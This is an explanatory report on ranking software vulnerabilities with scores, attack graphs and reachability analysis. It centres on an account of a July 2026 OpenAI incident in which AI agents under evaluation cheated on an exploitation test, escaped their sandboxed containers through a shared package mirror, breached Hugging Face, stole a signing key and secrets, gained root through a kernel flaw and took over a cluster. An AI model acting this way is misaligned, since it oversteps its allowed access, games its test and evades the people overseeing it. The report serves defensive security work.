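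A July 2026 case at OpenAI shows how a flaw's likelihood of being exploited worldwide can differ from the danger it poses on one machine. CVE-2026-53362, the flaw with the 7.8 score, is a memory-corruption bug in the kernel's networking code. According to the official CVE record, the Linux project published it on 4 July, and fixes were available the same day. NVD's *CVE-2026-53362 Detail* had no severity score at first. The 7.8 had probably appeared by 19 July, since the copy in OSV's *CVE-2026-53362* (2026) includes it and lists that date as its last change.

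Also on 19 July, 15 days after publication, AI agents used the flaw on OpenAI's own research systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in a sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted code) noticed that the host machine's kernel had the flaw. They retrieved an existing exploit and adapted it to the machine. The exploit gave them root access (full administrator rights) to the worker node, and from there they moved laterally through the connected environment. This was part of a longer intrusion. The flaw was an n-day, so a kernel update would have closed this route.

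The flaw's EPSS scores gave little warning of exploitation. WatchStack's *CVE-2026-53362* (2026), in an entry last modified on 22 July, put the probability of exploitation at 0.26% and noted that exploit code was available. CISA confirmed exploitation by adding the flaw to KEV on 27 August, 54 days after the flaw was published and 39 days after the agents had used it. A few days later, SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-53362* (2026) still showed an EPSS score of 1%, higher than the scores of only 41% of CVEs.

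LEV would not have revealed the earlier use either. By 27 August, one 30-day period had passed, and 24 days of the next. Even if the EPSS score had been 1% from the start, the result would have been under 2%:

1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.01 × 24/30) ≈ 0.018

The low EPSS probability may have been correct. If EPSS gives each of a thousand flaws a 0.26% chance of exploitation, two or three of them should be exploited, and this may have been one of them. A single case can't show whether the scores are well calibrated. But a team that could repair only 5% of its flaws would almost certainly have left this one out, whether it ranked them by EPSS or CVSS. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's test, most flaws on the CVSS list scored 9.8, two points higher than this one.

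KEV clearly identified the kernel flaw as exploited, but only after the attack. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems*, noted that CISA listed the flaw together with another that OpenAI's agents had exploited. The listing came a day after OpenAI published its technical report, which may well have been CISA's evidence. If so, the listing depended on a victim detecting the attack, identifying the flaw and choosing to publish. CISA's SSVC assessment, added on 28 August, recorded active exploitation, total technical impact and an attack that could not be automated. With those values, CISA's decision tree can lead to anything from routine tracking to immediate action, depending on how important the machine is.

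Oracle's *CVE-2026-53362* (2026) rated the flaw's impact "Important". The rating fairly described the harm the flaw could do, but did not distinguish it from the many other serious kernel bugs published that month.

### A triage of 481 kernel flaws

While OpenAI was still investigating, Linux administrators were arguing about how to handle the number of kernel CVEs. Jan Schaumann wrote on the public mailing list oss-security that ranking kernel changes one by one was no longer feasible. He doubted that language models would help much if they picked out a dozen urgent flaws one day and 25 more the next.

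On 23 July, Sultan Alsawaf, who works on the kernel team at the Linux distributor CIQ, posted a triage of all 481 kernel CVEs published since the start of the month (Alsawaf, 2026, *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*). He thought CVSS was of little use for finding the ones that mattered. He gave the example of Copy Fail, an earlier flaw that had also scored 7.8 and proved serious enough to become known by a name.

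Several of Anthropic's Claude models analyzed the flaws in five levels. Cheaper models handled the early levels, so the most expensive one studied only those that still looked dangerous.

| Level | Work done by the models | CVEs at the start | CVEs dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Screened the published metadata | 481 | 214 |
| 2 | Read the code change that fixed each flaw | 267 | 204 |
| 3 | Studied the source code to judge whether an attacker could exploit the flaw | 63 | 36 |
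| 4 | Tried to refute each remaining finding | 27 | Not given |
| 5 | Ranked the survivors and wrote the report | Not given | Not given |

The final report described nine flaws in detail and gave a one-line reason for dismissing each of the other 472. The triage cost about $192, or 40 cents per flaw. That figure excludes later work, such as writing a public post about the results and checking whether an attacker could combine several flaws.

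Alsawaf acknowledged that "a single model pass is not reliable on its own". Repeated checks showed that two flaws initially rated as routes to higher privileges could not be exploited that way, and corrected the reasoning about a third. He presented the exercise as evidence that models can help when later passes are used to check earlier ones, and did not claim that models triage flaws cheaply and correctly by themselves.

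His main conclusion was that none of the 481 flaws called for an emergency update across the industry, though a few were urgent for particular set-ups. He listed CVE-2026-53362 among the 472 that did not need urgent patching, saying that the kernel project had already fixed it and that an earlier error check made it unreachable on older kernels.

Both parts of this reason were accurate. According to the official CVE record, an error check used to stop the faulty operation, until a later change let it go ahead. But a fix in the kernel project's code protects a machine only after its owner installs it. The most serious flaws in Alsawaf's report had fixes too, so the existence of a fix can't explain why this flaw was less urgent. The models dismissed another flaw, which they described as having "escalation potential", for the same reason.

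Alsawaf had no way of knowing that the flaw was already in use. OpenAI had disclosed the wider incident two days before his post, but did not publish its technical report until late August. However, the agents had retrieved a public exploit for the flaw on 19 July. The five levels, as he described them, relied on metadata, code changes and source code, but not on a search for published exploits. Adding such a search would have taken little effort and might have moved the flaw up the list.

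The triage was also meant for general fleets of Linux machines, and he advised owners to install the remaining fixes on their normal cycle, not to ignore them. On a typical company server, the people who can run programs are mostly employees, so a flaw that requires a local account is less pressing. That reasoning does not apply to a research node that runs model-written code, and the list was not designed for such machines. The check for combinations was similarly limited, because it covered only whether the kernel flaws in the batch could strengthen one another. An attack path through a research cluster would usually combine one of those flaws with a stolen credential or an excessive permission.

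### What a low score leaves open

Exploitability scores help teams decide which flaws to fix first. A team that can fix only a few today should start with those in KEV, because attackers have already exploited them. EPSS can help rank the rest, and on the 2025 evidence it is a better guide than severity alone. Risk Based Prioritization, a practitioners' guide with contributors from Yahoo, CISA and the EPSS project, treats such rankings as a first pass. They apply to a flaw in general, so the owner still has to consider the machine it is on.

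A flaw may score low because it is hard to exploit, or because nobody has tried yet or reported an attack, so a low score does not establish that the flaw is safe to leave open. The cost of trying has fallen sharply. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that an unreleased OpenAI model had built working exploits for 948 kernel flaws, each giving root access, at a cost of about $1,280 per flaw. The absence of a public exploit used to suggest that an attacker would need scarce skills and a lot of time, but an attacker with a comparable model would need much less of either.

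This could also make EPSS's predictions less accurate. EPSS is trained on past attacks, most of which people carried out when exploits took more work to write. If attackers can easily produce an exploit for whichever flaw they find on a machine, how often that flaw is exploited elsewhere will be a weaker guide to the risk. Frequent retraining may correct some of this, but only for attacks that somebody detects.

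Alsawaf's report opened with a list of configurations for administrators to check against their own systems. An AI developer could also ask whether a machine runs code that nobody has reviewed. If it does, any kernel flaw that gives an ordinary user administrator privileges deserves a prompt fix there, even with a CVSS score of 7.8 and an EPSS score of 0.26%.

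## Ranking vulnerabilities by whether an attacker can reach them

CVE-2026-53362 had the same severity score on every Linux machine, but how much it mattered on a particular machine depended on who could reach the flaw. Defenders call this reachability, and they use the term in two senses. Network reachability is whether traffic or a credential can get from the attacker's position to the flaw. Code reachability is whether the program ever runs the vulnerable function.

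A flaw can be reachable over the network but not in the code, or the reverse. Suppose an image library mishandles one obscure file format. A web service that uses the library only to shrink PNG files may be open to everyone in the company but never run the faulty function. Another service may run that function on every file it receives but accept connections from only one machine. Different tools check the two kinds of reachability and make different mistakes, so a "not reachable" label means little until the owner knows which kind the tool checked.

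### How attack graphs work

An attack graph shows which parts of a network an attacker could reach over several steps. In its simplest form, each node is a position the attacker could hold, such as control of a machine or an account, and each edge is a move from one position to another. The move may use a software flaw, a stolen credential or an ordinary permission. An attack path is a route along these edges.

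The idea dates from the 1990s. Phillips and Swiler's *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* described a system that could trace attacks from outside or inside a network and find the paths that were most likely to succeed or took the least effort. Later tools, such as those in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* (2004), laid out each attack as a sequence of intruder actions. Checking every possible sequence can take far too long, because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the size of the network.

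*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) avoids this problem by assuming that attackers never lose access once they have gained it. The order of the attacker's steps then stops mattering, and the program only has to keep a growing list of what the attacker can do. It starts with the flaws a scanner found on each machine, the services running there and their privileges, the connections the network allows, the accounts people hold, and a policy on who may read or change what.

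The program then applies general rules to these facts. One rule is that if a machine runs a service with a remotely exploitable flaw and the attacker can connect to that service, the attacker can run programs on the machine with the service's rights. Another is that whoever controls a machine can connect to everything that machine can connect to. The program finds lateral movement by applying the rules repeatedly until they produce no new facts. It then lists every outcome it found that the policy forbids.

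On 2005 hardware, MulVAL analysed a network of 2,000 machines in about 16 seconds, although scanning a single machine beforehand took about four minutes. It could handle 84% of the Red Hat Linux flaws in a public catalogue, but had no rules for flaws that only leak or alter data.

Many steps in lateral movement don't use a software flaw, so another family of tools maps identities. These tools model what researchers call an identity snowball, in which an intruder takes over a machine, collects the credentials of people who have signed in to it, and uses them to take over more machines. The best-known tool is SpecterOps's BloodHound. It builds a graph whose nodes are the accounts, computers and security groups in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing access to Windows networks. Both administrators and real attackers use it, according to *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending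 Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022). A research cluster runs mostly on Linux, but its cloud identity system records similar relationships between accounts, groups and machines.

### Five steps to a weight store

Suppose an intruder controls a notebook in a small research cluster. The graph has five edges, each with an invented probability that the intruder can cross it.

| Step | How the intruder would do it | Chance of success |
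|---|---|---|
| Notebook to package mirror | Shared credential | 0.9 |
| Package mirror to administrator account | Leftover key | 0.5 |
| Notebook to build server | CVE | 0.3 |
| Build server to administrator account | CVE | 0.3 |
| Administrator account to weight store | Standing permission | 0.9 |

There are two routes to the administrator account. The route through the mirror works with a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the route through the build server with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If the steps are independent, the chance that at least one route works and the intruder then reaches the weights is:

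(1 − 0.55 × 0.91) × 0.9 ≈ 0.45

A vulnerability scanner would report only the two CVEs. If the team patches both, its list of open findings is empty, but the intruder can still go through the mirror:

0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405

The two patches have reduced the risk from 45% to 40.5%. Either one alone would have achieved the same reduction, because each closes the route through the build server. Deleting the leftover key instead of patching would reduce the risk to 8.1%. Removing the standing permission would close every path in the graph.

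These figures depend on the assumption of independence. An intruder skilled enough to exploit the first CVE might always be able to exploit the second, in which case the build-server route would work 30% of the time and the total risk would be about 55%. Patching would then reduce the risk by more, but still leave it at 40.5%.

A cut is a set of edges whose removal leaves no route from the foothold to the target. The minimum cut is the smallest such set or, if some edges are harder to remove than others, the one that takes the least total effort. Here the minimum cut is a single edge, the standing permission. If the administrator cannot work without that permission, the defender has to remove at least two edges, such as the leftover key and either CVE, because the two routes to the administrator account share no edge.

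Removing an edge usually means revoking somebody's access. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms* also counts added monitoring as blocking, and notes that the defender may first have to audit the edge, which takes considerable effort. A forgotten key, for example, is easy to delete once the owner is sure that nothing uses it. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2021) therefore limits how many edges the defender can block and looks for the best ones to choose.

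BloodHound uses a simpler measure, the choke-point score. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) defines it as the number of assets that can reach the network's most powerful systems by crossing a given edge. In the small cluster, with the weight store as the target, three other nodes can reach the administrator account and use the standing permission, so the permission scores 3. Only the notebook can reach the mirror and use the leftover key, so the key scores 1. If a thousand notebooks held the same shared credential, the scores would be 1,002 and 1,000, and the key would look nearly as urgent as the permission.

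### A test against two red teams

A cut closes only the routes that the graph contains, so the graph must be built from accurate facts. Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, ran what they believed was the first test of such a tool against actual attacks. They built networks for eight fictitious organisations, scanned 199 machines with a commercial vulnerability scanner, and entered the results into the tool, MulVAL. Two teams from the Swedish defence research agency and armed forces then attacked the networks for 48 hours, using only public tools and known exploits.

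| MulVAL's prediction for full control | Machines | Machines the teams took over |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 80 | 6 (8%) |
| Impossible | 119 | 34 (29%) |

The teams were more than three times as likely to take over a machine that MulVAL had rated impossible to compromise. In all 34 cases, they used a flaw that the scanner had not reported. One four-year-old Windows flaw that the scanner missed let the teams take over 24 machines.

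When Sommestad and Sandström manually added the flaws the scanner had missed, MulVAL correctly predicted only seven more of the 34. It modeled remote attacks as giving the intruder an ordinary user's rights, but these attacks gave full control immediately. With both errors corrected, MulVAL predicted all 40 takeovers.

The six successes among 80 "possible" machines are weaker evidence against the tool, because a team's failure to break in within two days doesn't show that nobody could. The networks were also unusually out of date, and the test covered one tool with one scanner, more than a decade ago. Even so, the tool would have badly misled a defender who left the 119 "impossible" machines until last.

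Identity graphs may do better, since a tool can read group memberships and permissions directly from the identity system instead of inferring them from version numbers. But a directory does not list a password that someone has pasted into a notebook. A graph would also miss the five-step path that AISI found through its own platform, unless somebody had written rules for that platform. Researchers have extended MulVAL's rules, and *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (2022) argues that combining these extensions would cover more kinds of attack. *ATAG* (2025) adapts MulVAL to applications built from AI agents.

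### Checking whether the vulnerable code runs

Version scanners flag a whole library if any function in it is vulnerable. Code reachability analysis tries to narrow these results by checking whether the program can call the vulnerable function.

Static analysis checks reachability without running the program. The tool reads the code and builds a call graph, in which each node is a function and each edge means that one function may call another. It then starts at the program's entry points, such as its main command, and follows the edges. If it never reaches the vulnerable function, it marks the flaw as unreachable.

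Reachability is hard to determine because code often doesn't specify which function a call will run. Several classes may each have their own version of a method called "save", for example, and the program chooses between them as it runs. *FIKA* (2026), which presents a tool for Java, compares three standard ways of handling this. The tool uses class hierarchy analysis, which misses the fewest calls because it keeps possible calls that the other two remove as unlikely. Some of the resulting paths can never run, so *FIKA* follows the static analysis with tests that try to run them.

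Runtime analysis records which functions run as a program executes. A vulnerable function that runs is certainly reachable, but one that doesn't run may still be reachable, because the program may not have received the input that triggers it. For example, a week of monitoring could miss a function that a training job calls only when recovering from a crash.

### How many alerts the analysis removes

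Checking whether a program can reach the vulnerable code can remove most of a scanner's alerts. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, examined 16 open-source projects written in Rust, Python, PHP and Ruby. Two scanners reported 113 flaws between them, and the researchers confirmed only nine by hand. One project received ten alerts about a large web library, mostly for attacks over the web, although it used only a small, unrelated part of the library.

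Zhou and colleagues then checked whether each project used the vulnerable functions. This left 42 alerts, including all nine real ones. The check removed 71 of the 104 false alarms, or about 68% (the paper reports 61.9%, which does not match its own counts). The sample was small and included only projects with fewer than 20 alerts, so the result is weak evidence of how well the check would work on a large research codebase.

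They also automated the analysis for 12 Go projects and reduced 121 alerts to 31. Go's vulnerability database lists the affected functions in machine-readable form. Most advisories for other languages describe them in prose, if at all, so a tool cannot identify the vulnerable function and look for calls to it. The makers of the scanners told Zhou and colleagues that this was a known bottleneck.

Python packages are also harder to assess because many contain native code, compiled from languages such as C. Machine-learning packages rely on it heavily for speed. In *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied the 100,000 most popular Python packages. Only about 2% bundled another project's native library, but through dependencies those packages affected 28% of Python's public package index. Some scanners ignore these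 bundled copies, while others check only the version number and raise false alarms about copies that a Linux distributor has already patched.

The results for one flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, show how many packages each check can rule out. Of the 241 packages that bundled the library, 179 had a vulnerable version number. When Alexopoulos and colleagues traced where each copy came from, they found that 102 lacked the fix. Python code in six of those packages could reach the faulty function.

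Across ten flaws, the researchers found 39 packages that bundled a vulnerable library and could reach the faulty function, and they confirmed each one by running a small program that reached it. They then analyzed 3,831 other packages that required a vulnerable version of a package and found that 312 could reach the flaw, a reduction of 92%. For Pillow, an image library often used in machine learning, the number fell from 3,424 to 104.

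A blunter method is to delete code that nobody uses. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022) reported that removing unnecessary files from machine-learning containers eliminated between 66% and 99% of their CVEs. Deleting a library is safer than marking its flaws as unreachable, because an intruder cannot make a program call a library that is no longer there. But if researchers later need a deleted file, they will have to restore it with its flaws.

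### Real cases that the analysis misses

A reduction in alerts is useful only if the dismissed alerts were false, because a tool that dismissed every alert would achieve a 100% reduction. In *When Static Reachability Says No*, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) checked this for two small Python programs. They built the call graphs with Joern, an open-source code analysis tool, and ran the programs, recording every function that executed.

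| Program | Functions marked unreachable | Of these, functions that ran |
|---|---|---|
| asciinema, which records terminal sessions | 123 | 113 |
| Sublist3r, which finds a website's subdomains | 24 | 19 |

These figures are minimums, because some of the remaining functions might run with other inputs. The researchers wrote some of the asciinema tests after seeing Joern's results, but the project's own test script ran 86 of the 123 functions. A separate scanner had also reported six possible security flaws in the programs. The analysis marked five of them as unreachable, but all five were in functions that ran.

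A few missing edges caused most of the errors. In asciinema, each subcommand, such as "record" or "play", has its own class. The program stores the class as a value and later runs whichever one the user asked for. Joern did not connect the two steps, so everything beyond them appeared unreachable. Restoring four edges made 50 of the 113 functions reachable.

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski chose programs for which Joern disagreed with a hand-drawn call graph, so 92% is not a typical error rate for Python. But other research they cite also found substantial gaps. PyCG, a widely used call-graph tool for Python, found about 70% of the calls in hand-drawn graphs but only 49% of the calls that researchers observed in 39 running projects. For JavaScript, one tool missed nearly 48% of the cases that people had identified as reachable. Eclipse Steady uses both static analysis and tests that run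 the program. It needed both to establish reachability in 7.9% of reachable cases in one study and 11.7% in a later one.

Alexopoulos and colleagues used PyCG for the Python part of their analysis. They confirmed the 39 directly affected packages by running code, but ruled out 3,519 dependents using a static call graph, which they acknowledge can miss calls determined at runtime. The true reduction may therefore be smaller than 92%.

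Research code has many such calls. A training program may read the name of a model or an optimiser from a configuration file and load the matching class, much as asciinema chooses a subcommand. Some downloaded models come with their own Python code, which the program loads at run time, so no earlier analysis could have included it. Each block of code a researcher types in a notebook adds entry points, so a function that was unreachable when the notebook was analysed may run later.

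To deal with this uncertainty, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried a rule that returned "unknown" whenever the graph looked incomplete around a function. It corrected 62 of the 113 errors in asciinema and 15 of the 19 in Sublist3r, but none of the five security findings, because the missing edges were several calls away from them. By contrast, *CAPE* (2026), a system for ranking vulnerabilities, treats a component that its analysis cannot reach as not exploitable. That conclusion is too strong given the Python evidence. A team can reasonably rank a flaw lower when the analysis finds it unreachable, but should confirm the result by running the program before deciding never to repair the flaw.

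### Exploitability statements

Suppliers can share the results of such checks in a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement. According to *Vexed by VEX tools* (2025), this is a kind of security advisory on whether a known flaw can be exploited in a particular product. It names the product and the flaw and gives a status, usually "affected", "not affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". A scanner that reads these statements can hide a finding if the supplier has declared the product unaffected, for instance because the product never calls the vulnerable function.

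This saves every customer from investigating the same alert. But VEX is only a format for communicating a conclusion, as Zhou and colleagues point out, and it does not check whether the conclusion is correct. If the supplier relied on an incomplete call graph, every customer's scanner will repeat the error.

A supplier also has to make assumptions about how customers will use the product. Anyscale's refusal to call Ray's open job interface a vulnerability shows how much a supplier's assessment can depend on those assumptions. If an AI developer modifies a library or connects it to other systems, its setup may no longer match what the supplier assessed.

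Developers can also write VEX statements for their own containers. Each statement needs to name the exact build, the entry points and the attacker's assumed position, and it should expire when the code changes. In a cluster that changes several times a day, statements could expire within hours, so they are practical only if software regenerates them with each build.

### Intruders who are already inside

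Security teams often lower the priority of flaws that cannot be reached from the internet. This makes sense for preventing an initial break-in, but an attacker moving laterally is already inside the network.

In the original MulVAL paper, Ou and colleagues ran the program on part of a real network with seven hundred users and found four vulnerabilities on its workstations. One was in an image library and let a remote attacker break in, so the administrators patched it. The other three were kernel flaws that required an account on the machine. Since "only trusted users" had accounts, MulVAL reported no remaining violation of the policy, and the administrators could leave the kernel unpatched and avoid a restart. The researchers expected this to be useful for other machines that owners hate to restart, including servers running long computations.

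A training cluster is that kind of system. But if an intruder steals one researcher's login, the conclusion no longer holds, even with the same kernel and network, because it depends on an assumption about who is using the account. Under MulVAL's own rules, anyone who can run a program on a machine can use a local flaw of this kind to take full control of it.

Shared services also create indirect routes. In a second example, Ou and colleagues imagined flaws in a web server and a file server. The firewall stopped outsiders from connecting to the workstations, but the web server could connect to the file server, which stored the programs that the workstations ran. The attack didn't need a flaw in the workstations. An intruder could take over the web server and then the file server, alter one of those programs, and wait for somebody to run it.

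The package mirror and the shared storage create similar connections in a research cluster. Two machines that cannot exchange messages directly may still be connected if one can write a file that the other will run. A firewall diagram does not show this connection, but an attack graph can if it includes file write permissions.

An attacker's position inside the environment also affects which code they can reach. If a program never calls a faulty function, an intruder who can only send the program input cannot reach that function. But someone who controls a notebook can load any installed library and call the function directly. This usually gains them nothing, because the function runs with rights they already have. It matters when the vulnerable code runs with greater rights and any program on the machine can invoke it, as with the kernel. A faulty function in a separate service, such as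 the job scheduler, is reachable if a request from the notebook can make the service run it.

### Recalculating from several footholds

None of this makes reachability useless. The defender can calculate it again from each position an intruder might plausibly hold. For the five-step cluster, the chance of reaching the weights would be:

| Foothold | No repairs | Both CVEs patched | Leftover key deleted | Standing permission removed |
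|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook | 45% | 40.5% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Package mirror | 45% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Build server | 27% | 0% | 27% | 0% |

The CVEs look like a minor problem if the attacker starts from the notebook. But an intruder who starts on the build server, perhaps through a tampered dependency, needs the second CVE to get any further, so patching it removes all the risk from that starting point. A team that considered only the notebook would have ranked that patch near the bottom. Removing the standing permission is the best choice for all three starting points, which is a stronger argument for it than a calculation from any one of them.

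The same approach can account for undiscovered flaws. Ou and colleagues assumed that one program on the network contained an unknown vulnerability, ran MulVAL, and repeated this for each program in turn. For 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of software, this took 12 seconds, and trying every pair of programs took 273 seconds. If a flaw in one program would let an attacker get from a notebook to the weight store, the developer is relying on that program having no zero-day.

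Keeping the facts current takes longer than the calculation. A developer can get some of these facts without waiting for the nightly scan, because its scheduler and identity system already record new jobs and access changes.

An analysis that starts from a notebook may also flag nearly every flaw as reachable in a cluster with few internal barriers, which leaves the team with the long list it started with. When Sommestad and Sandström counted any level of access as a success, MulVAL predicted all 40 takeovers but also listed the great majority of the machines the teams had failed to compromise. When nearly everything is reachable, minimum cuts and choke-point scores are more helpful because they compare how many paths each repair would close. Adding internal barriers would also make a yes-or-no answer about reachability informative again.

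A sensible rule is to lower a flaw's priority only if an intruder could not reach it from any foothold the developer considers plausible, and to record those footholds with the decision. If a machine runs code written by models, those footholds must include the container where that code runs.

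## The July 2026 intrusion in OpenAI's research infrastructure

In July 2026, a real intrusion began in containers of this kind. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could exploit software flaws. The test ran in isolated containers, and OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Many of the agents tried to cheat on the test. They broke into an internal package service, used it to reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face. Six days later, agents used the same service to take over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

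The agents had in effect carried out an assumed-breach test without permission or an agreed scope. OpenAI later published the dates of the attacks and of its repairs. Few other public records show so clearly how well scanning and patching work against an intruder on a research cluster.

### One package service for every container

The package service was a mirror running Artifactory, a program made by JFrog. OpenAI's evaluation containers had no direct internet access, but Artifactory did. Many jobs shared one Artifactory credential.

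The arrangement made some sense, because one service is easier to control than thousands of containers. But it let every container, however risky the code inside, send requests to a program with more rights and a better network position. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) pointed out in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that Artifactory is not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity apart. Agents in supposedly separate containers could therefore see traces of one another. Two of the reviewers work for METR, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

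### The repairs by date

By 26 May, agents in training runs had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity at about the same time. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run found a previously unknown flaw and used it with the shared credential to gain administrator rights over Artifactory.

The next day, 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, a search for services that accept connections. Responders traced it to the evaluation and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Two days later, the agents started running their own programs inside Artifactory.

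This continued until the agents overloaded the service, which stopped working late on 4 July. While recovering it, OpenAI's staff found an unauthorised administrator account. They took the service offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July they removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the requests agents could send. They also reported the flaw to JFrog. The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

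A few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service began running, agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw. On 13 July, agents used another unknown flaw to steal the key that Artifactory uses to sign administrator credentials. Anyone who holds that key can create new credentials at any time.

OpenAI did not notice the theft at the time. On 19 July, agents running a third model found the key material where earlier agents had left it, in a part of Artifactory readable without a login, and made themselves administrators again. Agents also read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets store that day, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. They took over the machine running Artifactory through CVE-2026-53362, the kernel flaw with the low EPSS score, and gained full control of a Kubernetes cluster.

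OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert at 12:03. The agents had read the secrets by 14:43 and controlled the machine by 15:59, but responders did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. (It was five o'clock on a Sunday morning in San Francisco when the alert came, though OpenAI did not give this as a reason for the delay.)

OpenAI's response on 20 July was much broader than its response two weeks earlier. It removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had taken over, and started rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. It initially blocked all outbound network access from research containers. It also blocked their access to Artifactory, and later removed Artifactory from that environment.

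### Ten weaknesses and one scanner finding

The table lists ten weaknesses that agents used in OpenAI's systems. The times run from the first known use, or from publication for the kernel flaw, so the real exposure was probably longer. OpenAI has not published its scan results, so the third column is an inference from how version scanners work.

| Weakness | Class | Would a version scanner have listed it? | Known time open | What closed it |
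|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Artifactory credential for many jobs | Shared credential | No | 54 days, from 12 May | Removal from new jobs, 5–6 July |
| First flaw that gave internet access | Software flaw; OpenAI did not say whether it was already known | Only if it had a CVE | 40 days, from 26 May | Limits on requests, 5–6 July |
| First flaw that gave administrator rights | Zero-day | No | 9 days, from 26 June | Block on the vulnerable functions, 5–6 July |
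| Second flaw that gave internet access | Zero-day | No | 12 days, from 8 July | Block on access to Artifactory, 20 July |
| Parts of Artifactory open without a login | Excessive permission | No | 12 days, from 8 July | Block on access to Artifactory, 20 July |
| Flaw that let agents swap a trusted container image in the cache | Zero-day, later CVE-2026-66384 | No | 11 days, from 9 July | Block on access to Artifactory, 20 July |
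| Flaw that exposed the signing key | Zero-day | No | 7 days, from 13 July | Specific mitigation, 20 July |
| Copy of the signing key in readable storage | Leftover signing key | No | 7 days, from 13 July | Rebuild from 20 July; OpenAI gave no date for replacing the key |
| CVE-2026-53362 in the Linux kernel | Known CVE | Yes | 15 days before its use on 19 July | Rebuild from 20 July; OpenAI gave no date for the kernel update |
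| Accounts that could open the secrets store or lead to control of the cluster | Excessive permission (inferred) | No | Not stated | Mitigation of the route to the cluster, 20 July |

Only the kernel flaw definitely had a public record that a scanner could match. Records for the Artifactory flaws came too late. Willison (2026) counted eight CVEs credited to OpenAI in the release notes for the repaired version, which JFrog published after the attack. Installing every available update by 18 July would have stopped one step on 19 July, the takeover of the machine. Agents could still have used the leftover key to make themselves administrators of Artifactory.

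Other automated tools might have done better. A configuration checker, for example, needs only one rule to detect that anonymous access is on. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026), JFrog warns in its release notes that attackers could chain several of the flaws into a critical attack if an administrator had turned on anonymous access. The setting is off by default, and JFrog advises against it on live systems. OpenAI did not mention the setting by name, but it recorded successful anonymous requests on 8 and 9 July, so something equivalent was evidently on.

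A penetration test from an evaluation container could have found the shared credential, the open storage and the excessive permissions without discovering any new flaw. The zero-days would have been harder to find, but if OpenAI had followed Ou and colleagues' approach and assumed an unknown flaw in Artifactory, an attack graph would have shown a route from every container to the internet. OpenAI has not said whether it had run such an analysis.

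### Why fixing each flaw was not enough

The repairs of 5 and 6 July worked against the flaws they targeted. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, and attempts to regain administrator rights failed on 9 July. Penetration testers retesting the original path would have found it closed. The repairs kept the agents from regaining administrator rights for eight days, until 13 July.

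Agents found another way to reach the internet within about a day of the evaluations resuming. OpenAI had closed individual routes through Artifactory, but the containers could still send requests to Artifactory, which could still reach the internet. Any other suitable flaw in Artifactory would therefore give the containers internet access again.

A simple calculation shows how little one repair helps in this position. Suppose that a service has eight unknown flaws that would each let an intruder out, and that a determined group of agents has a 30% chance of finding any particular one. If the chances are independent, the chance of finding at least one is:

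1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94

Fixing one flaw reduces this to about 92%, and fixing four reduces it to 76%. The 30% figure is invented, and some of JFrog's eight CVEs may not have provided a way out on their own. But fixing flaws does little against a persistent attacker until most of them are gone, and the defender cannot tell how many remain.

The alternative is to make a cut in the attack graph. OpenAI could have removed the service's route to the internet or blocked untrusted containers from reaching the service. It did the second on 20 July. Doing so two weeks earlier would have disrupted the evaluations, which needed to install packages, and OpenAI had to weigh that disruption against the risk from a flaw it believed it had fixed. But it knew by 6 July that agents had broken into Artifactory through a previously unknown flaw and used it to reach other systems, so it had good reason to expect them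 to look for another flaw.

OpenAI did not know on 13 July that its signing key had been stolen. Even if it had found and patched the flaw the next day, the key would have kept working, because a patch does not cancel credentials that an intruder has already copied. After a break-in, the owner has to assume that the intruder kept every credential the compromised system could read, and replace them all. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a response of this kind. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked the credentials that the agents had touched, and began replacing others as a precaution.

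On 27 June, however, the alarm worked and the responders correctly identified what was happening, but they decided to let it continue. OpenAI said that even on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that agents were communicating through the service or how much this mattered. Yet one team had observed the messages in May, and the responders had seen them in June. A red-team exercise might have helped where better scanning would not, because it also tests whether the people who receive an alarm tell those who can stop the work.

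### What the other accounts confirm

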